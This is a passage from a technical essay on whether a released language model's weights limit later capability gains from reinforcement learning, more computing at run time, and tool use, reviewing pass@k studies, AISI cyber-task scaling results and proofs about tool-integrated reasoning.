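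q*(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. To see why, one can rewrite the whole objective as β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ q*). A divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when *q* equals *q**.

Training of this kind multiplies the probabilities that the base model already assigns. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the base model is right with probability *c*, the ideal trained model is right with probability

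c · exp(1/β) / (1 − c + c · exp(1/β)).

With β = 0.1, the multiplier exp(1/β) is about 22,000. With β = 0.04, it is about 72 billion.

| Chance of a correct answer before training | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 96% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 98.6% |

At β = 0.1, an answer that appears once in a thousand attempts becomes the model's usual answer, which could look like a new skill to someone who had sampled the base model only a few times. An answer that appears once in a billion attempts gets the same boost but is still too rare to notice. The right-hand column shows that this limit depends on the penalty as much as on the base model, because with a weaker penalty the reward can make much rarer answers noticeable.

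Yue and colleagues removed the penalty in their main training runs, so it cannot have held those models back. A more likely cause is that a model has to produce a correct answer before training can reward it. GRPO, the algorithm behind many of these models, samples a group of answers to each question and scores each answer by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Yue and colleagues sampled eight answers per question. At that group size, about one group in 125 contains a correct answer if the model's success rate is one in a thousand, and about one in 125 million does if the rate is one in a billion.

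A small experiment in Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) fits this explanation. Yang trained a model with 8 billion weights on physics problems that it almost never solved. Reward raised the model's success rate on a problem only after it had produced a correct answer to that problem.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) consider a single question with a finite number of possible answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and a fixed base model that is sometimes but not always right. They assume that any answer with zero probability under the base model also has zero probability under the trained model. Under these assumptions, they prove that the reweighted base model above is the closest to the base model of all distributions that reach a chosen average reward. The set of possible answers stays the same. Every correct answer's probability rises by the same factor, so the proportions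 among the correct answers don't change.

The theorem supports the bounded view less than it seems to. It partly assumes its conclusion, since it rules out any answer that the base model could not give. That restriction also excludes very little in practice, because a language model gives every text a probability above zero. Wu and colleagues themselves note that reweighting can bring very rare solutions within practical reach.

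The theorem also implies that pass@k never falls for any *k*, but several experiments found that it does. Real training departs from the ideal because it works from small samples and adjusts weights that all questions share. Yang cites other researchers' explanations that small sample groups miss rare successes on hard problems and that training keeps reinforcing whichever solution is already most likely. A penalty does not necessarily help. When Yue and colleagues added a small one, pass@1 hardly changed but pass@128 was much lower.

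### Lucky guesses

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that pass@k overstates how well base models reason, because it counts a correct final answer even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. For example, every answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right answer to a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts.

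Guessing probably helps base models more than it helps models with further training, because base models' answers vary more. Wu and colleagues measured this variation as entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer. In a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights, entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61 after training with DAPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

Wen and colleagues tested the same pair of models with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the written reasoning, which a smaller language model checks several times, are correct. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every *k* up to 1,024. Its advantage was smaller on MATH-500. It had no advantage on Minerva, perhaps because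 the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the reasoning themselves. They found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 arithmetic problems that the base model solved least often. On the hardest AIME 2024 problems, they found one for 5 out of 6 with the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and for 4 out of 6 with the trained model. These samples are small. Wen and colleagues checked far more attempts, but they used a judge that can make mistakes. They inspected some of its decisions by hand.

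Programming should be a cleaner test, since a program that passes every check is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. But the two groups disagree even about the same pair of models. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, beat its base model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with up to 1,024 attempts. Wu and colleagues gave both models 2,048 attempts on two of those versions, and the base model scored 62.8% to the trained model's 62.5% on one and 64.1% to 63.4% on the other. Each gap is a single problem, so the models effectively tied. Both groups could be right if the base model catches up only after 1,024 attempts, or their test settings may have differed.

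The objection weakens the claim that trained models solve almost nothing new on AIME, but it does not establish that training created an ability. A base model that reasons correctly once in several thousand attempts will usually fail a test of 1,024 attempts, but reweighting can still make that rare success common.

### Prolonged training

Another objection is that most experiments stop too early. NVIDIA researchers developed ProRL, a method for running reinforcement learning much longer, and reported in 2025 that it enlarged the set of problems a model could solve. ProRL penalizes the model for diverging from a reference model, and periodically replaces that reference with the current, partly trained model.

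With this replacement, the reweighting formula starts each round from the probabilities that the last one produced. With β = 0.1, an answer with a probability of one in a billion rises to 0.002% in the first ideal round, about 33% in the second and over 99.9% in the third. So a limit that holds for one round of training need not hold for several. But the calculation assumes ideal training, and a real model would still have to produce the answer by chance in the first round.

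Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested two versions of the 1.5-billion-weight ProRL model on 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, programming, logic and general knowledge. The models had thousands of attempts at most questions. The second version solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. All eight trained models in the main comparison lost more questions than they gained.

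The 48 new successes may reflect abilities the model already had. If a model fails 8,192 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. One ideal round of reweighting with β = 0.1 would raise that rate to 89%.

On a task that involves colouring a graph with 20 points, the base model solved nothing on the first attempt and the ProRL model solved 88%. But the base model reached 90% by 4,096 attempts and was still improving, which suggests that training made an existing ability more reliable. Training is more likely to have created new ability on a puzzle called boxnet. The base model reached only 34.5% after 16,384 attempts, while the ProRL model had passed that level by 1,024 attempts and went on to reach 49.2%. Part of the gain may come from formatting, because the ProRL model had trained on puzzles from the same collection and the base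 model often gave its answers in a form that the checker did not expect. Wu and colleagues corrected for the format problems they found.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues designed their benchmark to leave more room for new abilities. They chose problems on high-school topics that common open models with up to 8 billion weights fail to solve in 1,024 attempts. The ProRL model and DeepScaleR, both trained by reinforcement learning, also did poorly on these problems with 1,024 attempts.

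Yang examined 20 released models, including the second ProRL version, and divided each rise in pass@1 into three parts. The first came from finishing more answers within the length limit, and the second from getting a larger share of finished answers right. The third, which Yang called reach, was the gain on problems that the base model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the loss on problems that the trained model failed in this way and the base model solved. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. On physics, at the length limit used in training, the ProRL model's whole gain came from finishing more answers within the limit.

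Yang then looked more closely at 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved. Of the 121 in the main check, the base model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts. For another 22, the trained model was no longer the only one to succeed when Yang generated the answers again, and for 9 the difference was due to the form of the answer. That left 3 that only a trained model had solved. Another 2 remained among the other 23 problems, for a total of 5 out of 144, or 3.5%.

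Yang's paper is a single-author preprint. All 20 models started from versions that already reasoned at length, so they may have had less left to learn. Yang built the main physics set from problems that one model could solve at least occasionally, but an unfiltered set of 671 physics problems gave similar results, with reach between −0.6 and 1.8 points.

Together these studies suggest that reinforcement learning sometimes extends what a model can solve, but usually by a small amount. Nearly all the models they tested have 32 billion weights or fewer. Yue and colleagues later reported the same pattern in a preliminary check of Magistral-medium, a stronger model from 2025. These results provide little evidence about the much larger training runs used for today's leading models.

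### Composing known skills

Training might also create an ability by teaching a model to combine skills it already has. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, all of which must succeed, and the model gets each step right half the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the task about once in a billion attempts. If training on shorter tasks raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the whole task about 21% of the time, even though none of the steps is new to it.

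Training directly on the 30-step task would probably fail, because the model would almost never produce a success to reward. The choice of practice problems can therefore matter more than the length of training. Yue and colleagues similarly suggest training on varied problems, so that a model gradually learns and combines general skills, as one possible way past the limit they found. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that ProRL's gains on puzzles such as graph colouring came about this way.

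Yang's closer reading of the models' answers is consistent with composition. Yang chose 40 physics problems that the base model solved in one to four of eight attempts and the trained model solved more often. A language model identified the step that made the trained model's answer right, and a second reader searched for that step in the base model's other attempts. On 12 problems, the answers differed only in form or grading. On the other 28, the readers identified 26 decisive steps, and the base model produced every one in at least one attempt. In 17 cases, it stated the step even in a wrong answer but didn't follow it through.

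Training taught the model no new steps in this example, so a defender of the bounded view can say it learned nothing new. But someone who wants a 30-step attack to work needs the whole sequence, and raising its chance of success from one in a billion to one in five would change what that person could do. For anyone limited to far fewer than a billion attempts, training brought the sequence into the model's accessible support.

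So far there is little sign of gains on that scale. Two methods, QuestA and KnowRL, supply hints or missing knowledge during training to help models with hard problems. Yang found that they added at most 1.8 points of reach. These results cover mathematics and physics problems with a single final answer, so they do not rule out larger gains on long tasks that a trainer can break into separate exercises.

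### Where new capability comes from

Li and Liu argue that the common description of supervised fine-tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery does not settle whether training has created a capability. They derive four regimes from their landscape of basins, tails and barriers.

In demonstration-covered elicitation, the model already produces the behaviour regularly, and the training examples show it clearly. Training makes the behaviour more reliable, as when a model learns to keep to a particular format. Both methods work well here without creating new ability.

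Tail reweighting makes a model's rare behaviour more common. Most of the gains that Yue and colleagues measured seem to be of this kind. Reinforcement learning can look much more creative than imitation in these cases because its checker selects rare successes. Li and Liu point out that the fair comparison is with supervised training on examples that a checker has selected in the same way.

Barrier-crossing discovery concerns behaviour that requires a series of unlikely steps. Ordinary sampling tends to fail before completing them all, so training has no complete success to amplify. The way the model generates its attempts has to change. A search program can keep promising partial solutions, a trainer can reward useful intermediate steps, and tools can supply information that the model lacks. Reinforcement learning can help create a capability here, but Li and Liu credit the combination of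 reward with these other mechanisms.

In the unsupported regime, the base model by definition assigns the behaviour zero probability. Every text has some probability under the model, so in practice the regime covers behaviour too rare to find with any feasible amount of sampling or search. A trainer then has to add new information, for instance through more data or a stronger base model.

It can be misleading to think of supervised fine-tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each method on the same collection of mathematics problems. On the Minerva benchmark, reinforcement learning gave the better single-attempt score, 40.8% against 36.0% for supervised fine-tuning. With 256 attempts, however, the base model solved 63.2% of the problems, the supervised version 66.9% and the reinforcement-learning version 55.2%, so supervised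 fine-tuning had widened the range of problems the model could solve and reinforcement learning had narrowed it.

How much further training can improve a released model therefore depends largely on what the trainer can add. A trainer with only the weights and a set of checkable problems will mostly make the model's occasional successes more reliable. Adding worked solutions from a stronger model can produce larger gains, as it did for the distilled Qwen model. Better models that appear after the release can supply more of these solutions, so even a careful estimate of what further training could achieve may become outdated while the released weights stay the same.

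## Whether gains from more computing at run time level off

People can use more computing at run time without changing a model's weights, either by drawing many separate answers or by letting one attempt run longer. Researchers usually measure this computing in tokens and plot the success rate against it. If the weights limit capability, the curve should eventually flatten. Many curves do, but some flatten for reasons that have little to do with the weights. Others keep rising, but so slowly that few people could afford the computing needed to gain a few more points.

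### How coverage grows with the number of attempts

Researchers also call pass@k "coverage". For a single problem, it follows the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance that each independent attempt succeeds.

For a whole set of problems, putting the average success rate into this formula gives too high an answer. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an example from MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answered correctly 27% of the time on average, which would mean 96% coverage after 10 attempts if all the problems were equally hard. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. The correct method is to apply the formula to each problem and then take the average, written E:

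C(*k*) = 1 − E[(1 − *p*)ᵏ].

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that when problems differ in difficulty, the average is always lower than the value the simple formula gives.

Repeated sampling soon solves the easy problems, so later progress depends on the hard ones. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, *k*, but the share of a whole benchmark left unsolved can shrink much more slowly, as a power of *k*. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this happens exactly when the distribution of single-attempt success rates follows a power law near zero. The result helps explain the smooth curves in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which modelled the logarithm of coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, as a power law in *k*.

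### What a flat curve would prove

Gains from repeated sampling shrink whether or not there is a ceiling. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that one more attempt adds E[*p*(1 − *p*)ᵏ] to coverage, an amount that never grows as *k* rises. Coverage approaches 1 minus the share of problems on which *p* is exactly zero. The paper constructs two imaginary benchmarks to show how hard this limit is to see. On one, success rates are spread smoothly all the way down towards zero. On the other, the model solves 53% of the problems at a rate of 19% per attempt and can never solve the rest. The formulas give these coverages:

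| Attempts | Smooth spread | 47% impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | 35% | 34% |
| 10 | 52% | 46% |
| 100 | 90% | 53% |

A tester who stopped at five attempts could hardly tell them apart, although one has a ceiling at 53% and the other has none.

A flat curve can also rise again. Suppose that on each attempt a model has a 30% chance of solving any problem in one half of a set and a one-in-a-million chance of solving any problem in the other half. Coverage reaches 50% by about 20 attempts and is still only 50.5% after 10,000, but it rises to 82% after a million. Since *p* is never zero for an answer short enough for a language model to write, no finite number of failures can prove a strict ceiling.

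A run of failures does limit how likely a few more attempts are to succeed. After 10,000 failures in a row, another hundred attempts have at most about a 3% chance of producing a success, at 95% confidence, but another million could still be almost certain to produce one. These figures assume that every attempt repeats the same procedure. A search program that builds new attempts from the best earlier ones might not follow the same curve.

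### Finding a correct answer and recognising it

Coverage counts a problem as solved if a correct answer appears anywhere in the pile, even if nobody can pick it out. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are correct, and that a verifier accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. In 10,000 answers, it accepts the 100 correct ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore correct about 17% of the time. In general, if the verifier accepts a share *t* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, the figure is

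*tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The number of attempts does not appear in this expression. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but does not make the accepted answer more trustworthy:

| Attempts | A correct answer exists | The first accepted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 50 | 39% | 16% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% |
| 500 | 99% | 17% |

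(The right-hand column counts a run with no accepted answer as a failure.)

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on short programming tasks. They used the benchmarks' original tests as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs against much larger test sets. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. In many cases, a weaker model could not have matched a single answer from GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Because wrong programs can also do damage, Stroebl and colleagues considered a penalty for accepting them. When the penalty was four times the reward for a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared.

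Iyengar repeated part of this work and found that, on one benchmark, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding, though it looks like the opposite, because GPT-4o writes so few wrong programs that most of its accepted programs are still correct.

Checking each answer with a second verifier helps less when both verifiers make the same mistakes, as real ones tend to. In the worked case, two verifiers with unrelated errors would together accept only 0.25% of wrong answers, and 80% of accepted answers would be correct. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that at least six of eight language models acting as judges had judged a given answer correct in a third of cases. Taking a majority of nine judgements instead of a single one made almost no difference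 on those problems, though it gained as much as 4.8 percentage points on a set of science questions. Accepted answers are also more likely to be wrong on difficult problems, because correct answers are rarer there. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, a 2026 paper, human experts rechecked accepted answers and found more errors among those that had taken many attempts to obtain.

When there is no verifier, a common method is to return the most frequent answer. On MATH, this left Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy near 43% while its coverage climbed to 98%. According to Bay and Yearick, this happens because more samples only make it clearer which answer is most common. If that answer is wrong, more samples make the method more likely to return it.

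These ceilings give the bounded view little support. They depend partly on the model's accuracy, but a better verifier can raise them after release without any change to the weights. If the verifier in the worked case accepted 0.05% of wrong answers instead of 5%, the ceiling would rise from 17% to 95%. An attacker who can test an exploit on a copy of the target has a far better verifier than someone who must judge an essay on medicine.

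### Longer attempts at cyber tasks

Running one attempt for longer differs from repeating it, because the model can notice a mistake and try something else. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this with the security firm Irregular. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each attempt at a set of narrow security exercises could use up to 50 million tokens. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. An attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

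*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on AISI's narrow tasks. It counted a curve as flat if its slope over the last doubling was less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, and by that standard all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones.

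Results are mixed on a longer exercise, a simulated 32-step attack on a network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, three of the five models were still completing more steps as the budget ran out. The oldest and newest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, had stopped improving. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average but did not complete every step each time. One exercise and five models are too few to show whether gains generally continue to 100 million tokens.

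The steady rise on the narrow tasks may come partly from the mix of tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that when a task would take a skilled person ten times as long, the fewest tokens any model used to solve it rose roughly five to ten times. If a test contains tasks of many lengths, each increase in the token budget lets models solve more of them, and the curve rises smoothly until the budget is large enough for the longest. The curve may then level off only because the test has no harder tasks.

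### The same models on other tasks

McFadyen and colleagues also ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside security. They used one simple scaffold, which summarised earlier work when the record grew too long and let the model submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table gives the average gain beyond the largest budget testers typically use. The gain per tenfold increase is a rough calculation from their figures.

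| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
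| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe both software benchmarks as having little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets. For TerminalBench, this is mainly because the tested budget was only slightly larger than the usual one. The TerminalBench curve was rising almost as steeply as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the budget limit. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on 12 problems and varied widely between models.

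The plateau is clearest on HealthBench, where all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Even there, it depends on how the tokens are used. When McFadyen and colleagues split 10 million tokens among ten separate attempts rather than using them all on one long attempt, the share of questions with at least one answer above a set score rose from 50% to 78%, though someone would still have to pick out the good answer. On FrontierMath, by contrast, three of the newer models did worse when the budget was split.

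The gains also depended on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers added 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it was not. Even the 9-point figure is generous, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct, whether or not the model would have chosen it.

Some of the flatness may come from a test rule that, to avoid waste, stopped an attempt once the model had submitted essentially the same answer three times. When models received no feedback, this rule ended at least 92% of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench before the budget ran out. A larger budget could not have helped those attempts unless something prompted the model to try a new approach.

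### Why other studies found plateaus

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) is closer to the bounded view. It reports that, for models released in each half-year it covers, performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens. The post came out of a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, and does not necessarily reflect MIRI's position.

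The method cannot show that any particular model levels off. Ruiloba Portilla collected published scores on four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, grouped them by the number of tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. The groups contain different models, so the average can fall just because the models that used the most tokens were weaker. The token counts appear to cover a whole run of a benchmark, which would put the budget per question far below the millions of tokens that AISI allowed. Ruiloba Portilla also notes that the data exclude repeated sampling with filtering, and finds that newer models can generally use more tokens before their scores peak.

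The post does give evidence that weights affect what a model can do with a given amount of computing at run time. To reach 70% on a set of science questions, some models needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about a tenth as much computing needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two counts differ by a factor of 14, which is about 1.2 orders of magnitude. More computing at run time can therefore make up for less training, at least over this range.

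*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) also reports a plateau when ten leading models worked for longer on a task. Its tests left out methods that compress the record of earlier work, which AISI and McFadyen and colleagues both used. A model that must reread an ever longer record may stop improving sooner than one that works from a summary.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) covers a much wider range, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, with four agent systems on four benchmarks. It scores solutions with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If someone can pick out the best solution, repeated sampling gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, because the best solution overall is ten times as likely to be in a batch that is ten times as large. All four systems kept improving across the whole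 range, but the gain from each tenfold increase peaked early and then shrank.

Results disagree partly because the tasks, models and budgets differ. Under the same scaffold, scores on HealthBench levelled off immediately while scores on TerminalBench kept rising. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones. Even on similar tasks, the range of budgets tested can change whether gains appear to level off. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens, whereas scores on SWE-Bench Pro hardly changed between 16 million and 30 million.

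### The price of a rising curve

A success rate that grows with the logarithm of the budget has no obvious limit short of 100%, but each equal gain costs more than the last. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of dangerous tasks at $10 an attempt, and each doubling of the budget adds 3 points. Reaching 50% would take ten doublings, or about $10,000 an attempt. Reaching 80% would take twenty, or about $10 million. A criminal group might be able to afford $10,000 an attempt, but $10 million would deter almost everyone except governments. In practice, money limits the gains for most attackers, so a claim about what a model cannot do has to state a budget.

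Falling prices move that practical limit. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a general index of AI ability has fallen by a median factor of 73 per year. That estimate tracks the cheapest model available at each date, so much of the fall may come from newer models and would not apply to weights downloaded earlier. Someone running old weights still benefits from faster chips and more efficient software. In the example, a tenfold drop in the cost of running the same model would pay for a little over three more doublings of computing at the original price, raising the success rate by about 10 points.

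## Whether tools and outside information add capability

A model that reasons for longer without tools still draws only on its weights and its prompt. Tools bring in computation and facts from elsewhere, including documents that people wrote after the model's training ended. If the weights limit later gains, that limit has to hold even when the model can use tools. Lin and Xu (2025) argue in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that it does not, and offer a proof.

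### The random-oracle proof

After Wu and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning cannot give a model answers outside its base model's support, Lin and Xu aimed to show that adding a tool can. They compare a text-only model with the same model connected to an outside program. When the connected model writes a call to the program, the program runs and its output becomes part of the text.

A language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so the proof uses a threshold, ε. The model's empirical support is the set of texts it produces with probability at least ε. This resembles accessible support, but with the budget expressed as a probability.

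The first half of the proof says that the system can produce anything the text-only model can, because it can leave the tool alone. The second half describes a problem that only the system can solve in practice. It uses a random oracle, an imaginary device from cryptography that answers each new query with *m* random bits and repeats those bits if the same query comes again. Nobody can work out the bits in advance. The system obtains them with one call, while the text-only model has to guess and is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. For any full solution *y* that contains the oracle's output, the two probabilities are related by

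q(*y*) = p(*y*) · 2⁻ᵐ,

where *p* is for the system and *q* for the text-only model. With 256 bits, the text-only model is less likely to write the solution by a factor of about 10⁷⁷. Any threshold between the two probabilities puts the solution inside the system's support and outside the model's.

Other researchers have repeated this conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025), for example, cites Lin and Xu for the claim that tools free a model from the limit Wu and colleagues described.

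### Where the proof falls short

According to the theorem, there is a probability threshold at which the system's support includes all of the text-only model's support and more. But the first half of the proof shows only that the system gives a probability above zero to every answer the text-only model can give. If support means any probability above zero (strict support), the tool adds nothing, because the text-only model could also write the oracle's output by luck.

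With a threshold, the first half no longer works. A system that often calls its tool has less probability left for answers that do not use it. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and the text-only model gives some answer a probability of 1.5 in a million. If the system calls the tool in half its attempts and otherwise behaves as before, that probability falls to 0.75 in a million, so the answer drops out of the support. The published argument therefore does not prove the theorem, though a better-chosen example might, because the theorem needs only one threshold and one family of problems.

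Offering a model a tool can make it less accurate. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offered a Python interpreter to Qwen3 models that had no special training in using one. On a set of hard mathematics problems, a 30-billion-weight model's accuracy fell from 66% to 58%, and its pass@4 from 79% to 68%. The model almost never called the interpreter, so the instructions about the tool alone seem to have disturbed its reasoning.

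Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, use the same reasoning as Lin and Xu to prove that allowing a model more searches can never lower its success rate. Their own results contradict this. They gave a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights a search tool and asked it questions that compare two things. With one attempt per question, it answered 31.6% correctly when limited to two searches and 18.6% when limited to five. With 64 attempts, it solved 82% under either limit.

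That last result suggests a simple fix, which is to switch the tool off in half the attempts. Each answer is then at least half as likely as it was with the tool always on or always off, so doubling the number of attempts roughly makes up for the loss. The gap in the proof therefore matters little to someone who can make the extra attempts, but it matters more to a tester who runs a model only with tools and treats the score as the best the model can do.

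The random oracle example shows that a system can do something its model cannot, but it does not show whether the model contributed. A two-line script with no model could send the query and print the output, and the weakest model able to copy a query into a call would do as well as the strongest.

Real tools also differ from a random oracle, which is an idealised hash function. Actual hash functions follow published algorithms of a few thousand simple operations, which a text-only model could in principle write out one by one. For computation of this kind, the tool's advantage is that it does the work more efficiently.

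### Ten million steps in a few dozen tokens

Lin and Xu's second theorem concerns the number of tokens a solution takes. Suppose a problem requires checking every whole number up to ten million. A Python loop that does this takes a few dozen tokens, however high the limit. A text-only model has to write out each check. At ten tokens a check, that comes to 100 million tokens, and a single error can spoil the result. A model that made one error per million checks would get through all ten million without a mistake only about once in 22,000 attempts.

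To make this precise, Lin and Xu group solutions that use the same underlying method and call each group a strategy. A strategy is feasible under a budget of *B* tokens if the model gives some version of it a probability above zero and that version fits within *B*, counting the prompt, the model's writing and everything that passes to and from the tool. For any budget, they argue, some problem is large enough that its strategy is feasible with the tool and infeasible without it. (The theorem as worded has one problem size defeating every budget, but the proof chooses the size after the budget, which is the sensible reading.)

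The argument is sound for the loop but weaker for another of their examples, solving a large system of equations with one call to a numerical library. A system with 1,000 unknowns has a million coefficients. If these are in the prompt, they use up the budget with or without the tool. The call is short only if the numbers are already in a file the program can read.

The theorem also concerns strategies, so even if it rules out one way of solving a problem, another may still work. For example, a model asked to add up the numbers from one to ten million can use a schoolbook formula that gives the total in one line, instead of doing ten million additions.

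A more serious gap is that the budget counts tokens but not the tool's computation. The code for a loop of 10³⁰ steps is almost as short as the code for one of ten million, but at a billion steps a second the longer loop would run for about 30 trillion years. It would still count as feasible under the theorem. Task complexity, the measure based on program length, similarly leaves out the length of any software library that a program calls. Both measures can therefore greatly understate the work behind a short piece of text.

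Tools increase what a system can do within a realistic budget, since an ordinary laptop can run a ten-million-step loop in seconds. The limit then depends on the speed and price of computers rather than on the length of the model's text.

### Qwen3-8B with a Python interpreter

Lin and Xu also ran an experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, by reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems while it could run Python code. They then tested it on 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, choosing problems whose answers software could check reliably. Pass@k on those problems was as follows:

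| Attempts per problem | Text only | With Python | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 15.4 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 68.7% | 17.2 |
| 64 | 62.7% | 78.0% | 15.3 |
| 256 | 68.4% | 82.0% | 13.7 |

The version with Python solved about as many problems in 8 attempts as the text-only version solved in 256. When each version had 256 attempts, 15.4% of the 512 problems were solved only by the version with Python, and 1.8% only by the text-only version. The gap between the two versions narrowed after 8 attempts, but by less than a percentage point with each of the last few doublings of the number of attempts. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, base models caught up with trained ones within tens or hundreds of attempts.

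Python may not account for the whole difference, because the two columns appear to differ in training as well as in tool use. Lin and Xu label the text-only model in the pass@k comparison "Qwen3 8B" and contrast the result with earlier findings about base models, which suggests that it is the released model without their extra training. They also trained a second model by reinforcement learning without the tool, and they compare its accuracy during training with that of the Python version. They do not report pass@k for the released model with Python, which would have separated the effect of the tool from that of the training.

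Training may have produced part of the difference between the two versions by teaching the model to finish within the token limit, which has little to do with Python. Both versions had to finish within 16,384 tokens, the same limit Lin and Xu used in training. Yang had found that another model's entire gain on physics problems came from learning to finish in time.

Results on the least computational problems suggest the same thing, although Lin and Xu interpret them differently. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, rate each problem from 1 to 5 by how far standard computation could solve it. Even on problems rated 2.5 or lower, the Python version was about 9 points ahead at 256 attempts. Lin and Xu conclude that the model uses code for more than calculation. In one case, it tried several sets of numbers in Python before settling on an algebraic proof. Their explanation is reasonable,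 but general improvement from training would also produce a gain on problems where computation helps least.

### Separating the tool from the training

Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, come closer to a clean comparison. Their task was Countdown, in which a model must combine three or four given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They trained one model to reason in text and another to use a calculator, both from worked examples, and then gave each the same amount of reinforcement learning. On 1,024 new problems, the single-attempt scores were:

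| Training | No calculator | Calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 26.4% | 35.8% |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 56.6% |

With one attempt per problem, reinforcement learning added more than 20 points with or without the calculator, while the calculator added 6 to 9. With 16 attempts, the calculator made the larger difference. It raised the score of the models with reinforcement learning from 66.6% to 74.0%, while reinforcement learning raised the score of the models with a calculator only from 73.7% to 74.0%. So training mostly helped the models succeed more often on problems they could already solve, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments, and the calculator increased the number of problems they could solve.

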